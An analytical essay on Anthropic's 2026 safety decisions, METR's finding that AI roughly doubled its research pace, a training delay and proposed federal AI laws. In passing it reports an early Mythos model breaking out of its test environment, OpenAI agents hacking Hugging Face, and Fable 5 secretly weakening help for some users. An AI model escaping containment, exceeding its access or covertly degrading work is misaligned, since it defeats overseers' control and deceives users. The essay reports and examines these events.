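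Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the announcement in the context of a record share sale and growing public hostility to AI. Anthropic filed for that sale eight days after the announcement. The leak of the draft bill two days before the announcement is unlikely to have prompted it, because a $48 billion fund takes longer than that to design. The share sale is a much more plausible influence on the timing. A selfish company might well promise a fund like this to help the sale go smoothly, especially if it kept control of the shares. Actual donations would be far stronger evidence of unselfish motives than the promise is.

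### The other five

Of the remaining decisions, the refusal to sell to companies controlled from China is the easiest to put a dollar figure on. In February Amodei said Anthropic had forgone several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the US government had designated as Chinese military companies. By Bloomberg's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was a little over $9 billion at the end of 2025. A loss of $500 million would have been about 5% of that, and less than 1% of the $65 billion rate Anthropic reached by August.

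That was a real loss, but a selfish company had good reasons to accept it. Stratechery points out that competitors, mostly in China, train cheap open models on the outputs of leading American ones, which makes it hard for companies like Anthropic to recover what they spend. Selling Claude to those competitors helps them train models that could replace it. The ban may also have kept Claude out of military projects, but since it served both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, it doesn't show which of the two motivated the decision.

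Anthropic's support for export controls has the same weakness, because controls on advanced chips hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei argues on safety grounds that democracies need to stay ahead, and a longer lead can allow more precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. However, a selfish frontier company wouldn't necessarily favor the controls. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, which suggests that the position does a company more harm than the position's opponents assume, perhaps in relations with chip makers or the White House.

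Publishing the essay "Policy on the AI Exponential" on 10 June required the least sacrifice of the nine decisions, because asking for regulation does a company little harm until the government grants it. Amodei complained that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" while policy was "moving very slowly", and asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Two days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models by a different legal route, and Anthropic objected. The objection was consistent with the essay, because Amodei had wanted a predictable procedure and got an order at 5:21 p.m. with no specific explanation of the danger. But the bill Anthropic later gave to Congress is the best test of whether he meant what he wrote, and it made blocking releases very difficult.

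His support for state laws was riskier, since he says backing SB 53 was politically dangerous at the time. But the law burdened Anthropic less than other companies, because Anthropic already published most of what the law required.

The long reports are more valuable than they sound. Deep in Fable 5's 319-page system card, Anthropic disclosed that it would secretly weaken the model for some users. Researchers found the passage almost immediately, and Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. A company that published less would have avoided the embarrassment, and its customers would never have known about the policy. The law now requires some of this disclosure, but Anthropic publishes a good deal more than is required.

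### If one motive explains them all

Amodei pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of the nine decisions. He has a fair point, because if any sacrifice can be dismissed as a bid for later gain, no company could ever show that it was sincere.

Amodei wants readers to consider the decisions together, because nine separate coincidences would be hard to believe. In the invented example, a sincere company was three times as likely as a selfish one to make the sacrifice. Nine independent decisions of that kind would favor sincerity by 3⁹ to 1, or nearly 20,000 to 1, which would settle the argument.

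But the nine decisions aren't independent. A reputation for caution helps Anthropic recruit researchers, and it probably helps sell Claude to cautious businesses too. A selfish company that valued such a reputation enough would make most of these decisions for that reason alone, and nine decisions with a common motive may be little stronger evidence than one. Stratechery similarly argues that Anthropic's safety policies keep turning out to be good for business. When Anthropic released Fable 5, for instance, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it had promised not to keep. Anthropic said this was to detect attempts to get around its safeguards and promised not to train on the data, but Stratechery expects that it eventually will.

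The refusal to the Pentagon survives this better than the rest, because a company protecting a commercial reputation would normally stop before the government threatened to seize control of its product. Anthropic's share filing is also slightly in Amodei's favor. Mowshowitz found that it played down the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. If Anthropic's sacrifices were mainly meant to impress investors, this was a strange place to stop mentioning them. (A less flattering explanation is that its lawyers didn't want investors to worry.)

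Stratechery accepts that Anthropic's leaders are sincere but worries that they believe in the mission so completely that they can justify almost anything that serves it. No costly signal can resolve that worry, because a fanatic would also pass every test of sincerity in this section. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth makes greed a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a desire for control.

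### Misuse and loss of control

Five of the nine decisions are mostly about keeping AI away from people or governments that might misuse it: the biology safeguards, the Mythos delay, the military restrictions, the export controls and the China ban. The state laws, the June essay and the reports cover both misuse and loss of control. The fund covers neither, and none of the nine is mainly about loss of control.

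This is a serious gap, because loss of control was Amodei's main reason in September for calling on the industry to slow down. He could answer that misuse is the more immediate danger, since customers already use models that can help with weapons and hacking. He could also say that Anthropic discloses its models' bad behavior in the reports, and that much of its alignment spending doesn't look like a sacrifice because it is part of the budget. Anthropic had also adopted embedded evaluators by then, which would have been a better ninth item than the fund.

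The omission matters most for internal use. A filter on biology questions protects the public from Claude's customers, but not from a model that misbehaves while doing research inside Anthropic. The early version of Mythos broke out of its test environment months before any customer could buy the model. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in its share filing that the core of its business plan is using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic gave up sales, goodwill and shares in the nine decisions, but none of the decisions limits that plan.

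OpenAI had already shown what such a sacrifice might look like. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it paused parts of its training for two weeks, and as Kahn reported in August, it kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it added new controls. OpenAI had just suffered an alarming incident and could hardly have done nothing, so this was partly forced. It was still a direct cost, paid to reduce the risk of losing control, and Amodei had nothing equivalent to list in October. (Anthropic delayed a training run of its own in November.)

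### Who gets to decide

Four of the nine decisions Amodei cited, on biology, Mythos, the military and China, concern who may use Claude and for what. He counts them as sacrifices, but some critics see them more as a private company exercising power over everyone else.

The secret weakening of Fable 5 gave these critics their best evidence. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, so it limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models, such as work on training systems or AI chips. Its other safeguards visibly passed a request to a different model, but this one kept the user on Fable 5 and made it worse at the task. Anthropic could do this by secretly altering the user's request, adjusting the model's internal activity, or making small changes to the model itself. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than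 one in 1,000 organizations.

Those affected would not have known, so a researcher whose experiment failed couldn't have told whether the idea was bad or Claude had limited its help. Anthropic soon switched to visible fallbacks and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It still restricted the work itself, citing its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing models, and the need to stop foreign adversaries from catching up.

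Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing, at least until somebody else caught up and had to follow the same rule. His proposal would help more companies reach the frontier, which is a serious risk if some are careless. But it shows the flaw in Anthropic's policy as a safety measure. If using Fable 5 to build AI is dangerous, Anthropic's own use of the same technology is part of the danger, yet the company restricted only its customers.

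Stratechery went further and concluded that Anthropic thinks nobody else should make frontier models. That doesn't follow from the policy, since most companies refuse to help their competitors, and Anthropic says its restriction is standard across the industry. Stratechery makes a stronger point when it notes that, a few months after the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company showed it could and would secretly alter its product to suit its own policy preferences.

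David Sacks made the political version of the argument in August. On the podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker claimed several people had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't directly addressed it. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which a company frightens the government into writing rules that only that company can easily meet. He said an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver's license offices known for long lines, and would leave the country behind China. He said Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize."

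Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, but denied that only one or a few companies would be left. He wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models", which anyone can download and run, while dealing with their particular risks.

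This is a good answer on regulatory capture, because a rule that exempts small companies is unlikely to be a plot to crush them. Kahn added that many industries stay competitive under safety regulation, including San Francisco's more than 3,000 restaurants. The answer is weaker on access, because exempting start-ups gives them no say in whether Anthropic sells them its best model, answers their biology questions or includes them among its 50 trusted partners.

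Anthropic can defend any single refusal by pointing out that customers can go elsewhere. In his February statement, Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another contractor. But the race to the top depends on Anthropic being at the frontier, and this defense weakens as that strategy succeeds. If Claude is clearly the best model, a refusal from Anthropic matters much more than one from the tenth-best laboratory, and the company's private rules more closely resemble public policy that nobody voted for.

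Karpf, who disagrees with Sacks about regulation, reached a similar conclusion. He thinks people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Karpf wants government regulation, while Sacks would rather spread the technology widely. Sacks's remedy is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic reported about biological weapons, because a dangerous capability can't be withheld from anyone once it has spread. Legislation is the more promising way to take these decisions away from Anthropic, and Amodei has asked for it. Until it passes, Anthropic still has to decide what to sell and to whom, and releasing everything to everyone would also be a decision. Anthropic can make those choices less arbitrary by keeping restrictions visible, giving reasons for them and letting outsiders review refusals.

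### Comparing the two lists

Amodei's nine items and Calvin's nine can't be compared in a common unit. The fund is measured in shares, the China ban in lost revenue, and the Mythos delay in months. Calvin's most important item may be the abandoned promise to pause, which has no obvious monetary value.

Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old promise would have forced Anthropic into a pause costing it $100 billion. Dropping the promise was then worth $10 billion to the company, perhaps more than all of Amodei's other items combined, excluding the fund. If the chance was 1%, dropping it was worth $1 billion, roughly the guess above for the Mythos delay. These figures are invented, and nobody outside Anthropic could improve on them much, so anyone can choose assumptions that make either list add up to more than the other.

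Each man also picked his own examples. A company of Anthropic's size makes hundreds of decisions a year in which safety and business conflict, and almost any such company could list nine that look noble and nine that look greedy. OpenAI could list its two-week pause, its postponed share sale and its support for outside audits, and few of Anthropic's admirers would take that as proof of OpenAI's good character. A fairer comparison would cover every decision of a certain kind, such as model releases or positions on bills, and record how often the company chose safety and what it gave up.

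Even that count would measure only how much Anthropic is willing to give up, which doesn't answer Calvin's complaints about its speed. Anthropic has given up enough, above all in the dispute with the Department of War, that it probably doesn't care only about money.

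## November and December 2026: a training delay and a fuller admission

Two weeks after Amodei called Claude's share of the research ordinary business, METR published an outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Over the next five weeks, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for such a speed-up and delayed training its next model, and Amodei admitted more about the leaked bill than he had in October.

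### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR called the access "unprecedented" in a passage reprinted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). However, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

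METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

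| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last row is the best reason for doubt. METR explained it by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration is probably not real. The benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's newest models already do so well on many of them that further progress is hard to measure.

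Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at public models could instead conclude that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe, and including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had contributed to the start of the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported "signs of life".

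### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

1. **Better methods have to supply all the extra progress.** On the growth figures in the old RSP, fitting two years of progress into one while computing power still grows only 4.2-fold means that methods must contribute about 296-fold instead of the usual 8.4-fold. That would once have taken 2.7 years. Cotra's own estimate is that methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
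2. **Researchers also need computing power for experiments.** In a simple economic model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × computing power). Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power then takes 4 to 9 times the labor.
3. **The easy discoveries run out sooner.** After several months at the faster pace, each new improvement takes more work, so Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps tenfold.

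Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. Cotra stresses how uncertain all this is, and the second step is the most doubtful. If labor accounted for 70% of the effect instead of half, making discoveries 2.7 times as fast would take about four times the labor, not seven.

A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with Claude leading only 26% of development tasks. Even if those tasks took no time, Claude would have to cut the time people spend on the rest by about 86%. Perhaps it does, and the share of tasks it leads is a poor measure of how much it helps. But it would be strange to call even a fourfold speed-up ordinary business.

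The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic said it removed the information because it could accelerate other AI developers.

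That is a respectable safety reason, since detailed advice on speeding up AI research could make the race worse. A company would also want to keep such advice from its competitors for commercial reasons. Publishing everything might not have settled the matter, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lorica reported that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most worrying findings and among the hardest to check, because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agreed, though he also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all. With a subpoena, lawmakers could read the evidence in confidence, without passing it to Anthropic's rivals, and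 would not have to base a law on whatever the company chose to release.

Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, Bot Mutiny reported. The company may have had a harmless reason. But this figure could have been the best evidence for judging Calvin's complaint about massive spending on AI research, and it is a pity that the evaluators didn't get to measure it.

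### The August risk report

In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR read, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

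METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The gap of 0.03 matters mainly because two is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but too confident that its models had not crossed the threshold.

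METR had been harsher in May about the same part of the February report, finding that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR criticized the sample size, the wording and the assumption that people can judge their own speed-up accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which is close to what METR later reported.

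Karnofsky had hoped that looser promises would relieve the pressure to find that a model was below a threshold. By August, crossing this threshold no longer forced Anthropic to stop, yet the public wording still favored the conclusion that suited Anthropic. But Anthropic gave METR the private report that revealed the discrepancy and let METR write about it. In this case, embedded evaluators caught the kind of problem they are supposed to catch.

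### Meeting the threshold

In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. Either an observed or an expected doubling in the rate of progress counts toward the threshold, and Anthropic specified that it was relying on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models."

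Cotra thought the observed evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement may be partly about the baseline. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the RSP requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's average, a speed-up of 1.9 becomes about 1.7. Anthropic therefore had a reasonable argument for its wording, but the dispute was over whether it had crossed the threshold or was about to.

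Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to pause, because the RSP's promises to delay also depend on its competitors. The most likely immediate effect is that Anthropic will probably have to commission an outside review if it redacts its next Risk Report as heavily as it redacted METR's assessment.

### The delay, the pause and the wait

On 30 November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

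Amodei said he could extend the delay beyond the announced minimum of six weeks if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

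Along with the delay, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its existing models stayed on sale. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

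These steps fill part of the gap in Amodei's October list, which contained nothing aimed mainly at loss of control. The 14-day wait is the more interesting step because it restricts Anthropic's own use of Claude in research. Anthropic had also changed course. Mowshowitz had read the October share filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and five weeks later Anthropic was slowing down slightly on its own.

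Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay, while criticism from the AI safety community grew. Investors might have been relieved about security, or might have thought six weeks would cost little. The rise doesn't make the delay insincere, but it does make it a weaker costly signal than the refusal to the Pentagon.

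On LessWrong, a commenter named RogerDearnaley objected that people were treating the announcement as only a delay, when moving researchers to safety work was a separate loss. That seems right, because if the hundred capable engineers stay in safety work, their old teams will be without them for longer than the six-week delay.

### Why six weeks might be worth three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, thought it would have almost no effect. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought the true figure was slightly higher.

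The estimate assumes that Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. Researchers keep finding better methods, so training starts from a better design, which makes up for most of the lost time. The remaining loss of two and a half days is only about 6% of the delay.

Lifland expected much more from waiting periods. The project estimated how much these would delay the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

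| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

A waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs. Each new model joins the research late, so the model after it arrives late too. But for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that it applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposed rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

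The two men are measuring different things. A company can lose six weeks against its competitors while barely delaying the arrival of dangerous AI, and Amodei's main purpose was to gain time for security and alignment work before training this model. If the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay has done some good, whatever the modelers say about the date. The estimate is a good answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic has slowed the frontier, which is what the essay's title implies.

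Lifland's larger disagreement is about China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

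Amodei estimates that American models are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most periods, and in September he hoped for an extra year or two of alignment research. A slowdown that long would erase the lead unless China slowed down too. He wants tighter export controls to hold China back, which might extend the lead, but probably not by enough.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy itself. He doubts that competent operations and moderate caution are enough, and thinks the "top" Anthropic is racing toward is still woefully inadequate. On that view, a slightly slower race is welcome but doesn't change much.

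### The law Amodei now wants

In October, Cimino had said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to put into a bill. The November essay outlined five principles for federal legislation.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test every frontier model.
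3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly an employee's access check that each company's safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government can stop companies from training or using models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

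This differs greatly from the leaked draft, which let evaluators certify themselves and required Commerce to persuade a judge before anyone could block a model. Amodei now wanted a defined administrative process that covered internal training as well as releases. He also wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm they cause through carelessness.

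Mowshowitz strongly agreed about the states and about liability. Lifland supported the first three principles and the waiting period, but preferred to replace the fifth principle with a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. A regulator can count chips, but nobody yet knows how to judge well whether safety has improved enough to match a model's abilities. The companies will dispute every such judgment, and they will have most of the evidence.

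### The exchange with Charlie Bullock

Amodei made his fullest admission in a post on X on the night of 6 to 7 December. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had earlier criticized the draft bill's self-certified evaluators, had challenged Anthropic's record on AI legislation. Amodei defended that record at length on the California bills, but conceded that the federal draft's preemption clause was too broad, that he had not read the draft, and that the mistakes were "ultimately my fault."

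Amodei's December apology was considerably better than his October one because he named a fault in the bill itself and blamed himself for it. In October he had conceded only that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

The fuller admission came seven weeks after the leak and required little change in Anthropic's policy. Cimino had already promised to revise the preemption language, and the November essay had rejected broad preemption. The admission was embarrassing for Amodei personally. In 2024 he had himself drafted alternatives to SB 1047, a bill for one state. Two years later he let his company give Congress the text of a national law that he had not read, in the same autumn that he was telling the world AI had to slow down.

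Because Amodei had not read the draft, it is less likely that he personally chose weak rules while asking for strong ones in public, and more likely that Anthropic's lobbyists were working toward a different law than he was. Critics of corporate influence have reason to worry about that even if they trust Amodei, because congressional staff deal with the lobbyists far more often than they read his essays.

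Amodei also promised that Anthropic will support five measures, presumably the five principles of his November essay. In the headline of its translation of the post, 凤凰网 emphasized that he would push for the guardrails personally and wanted federal rules to be a minimum standard. His personal attention would address the most obvious failure in October. Publishing the revised draft before Anthropic gives it to anyone in Congress would address it too, because people like Bullock and Calvin could find the problems first.

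### The federal bills of early December

Congress was also considering AI legislation. In early December Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, described three major federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place.

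The bills had come to match Amodei's November position on preemption. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act had changed the most, since its July version would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so states that want strict rules will have to keep writing them.

The other two proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These two measures closely resemble Amodei's third and fifth principles. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This may be stricter than the liability Amodei supports, which would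 depend on whether a company took reasonable care.

Now that these bills have been proposed, Anthropic can no longer say that Congress won't consider anything stronger than its October draft, though it can fairly say that a bill with only one Republican backer is far from passing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures also wouldn't take effect for 18 months. If Anthropic keeps up the pace METR estimated, it would make three years of progress at the old rate in that time.
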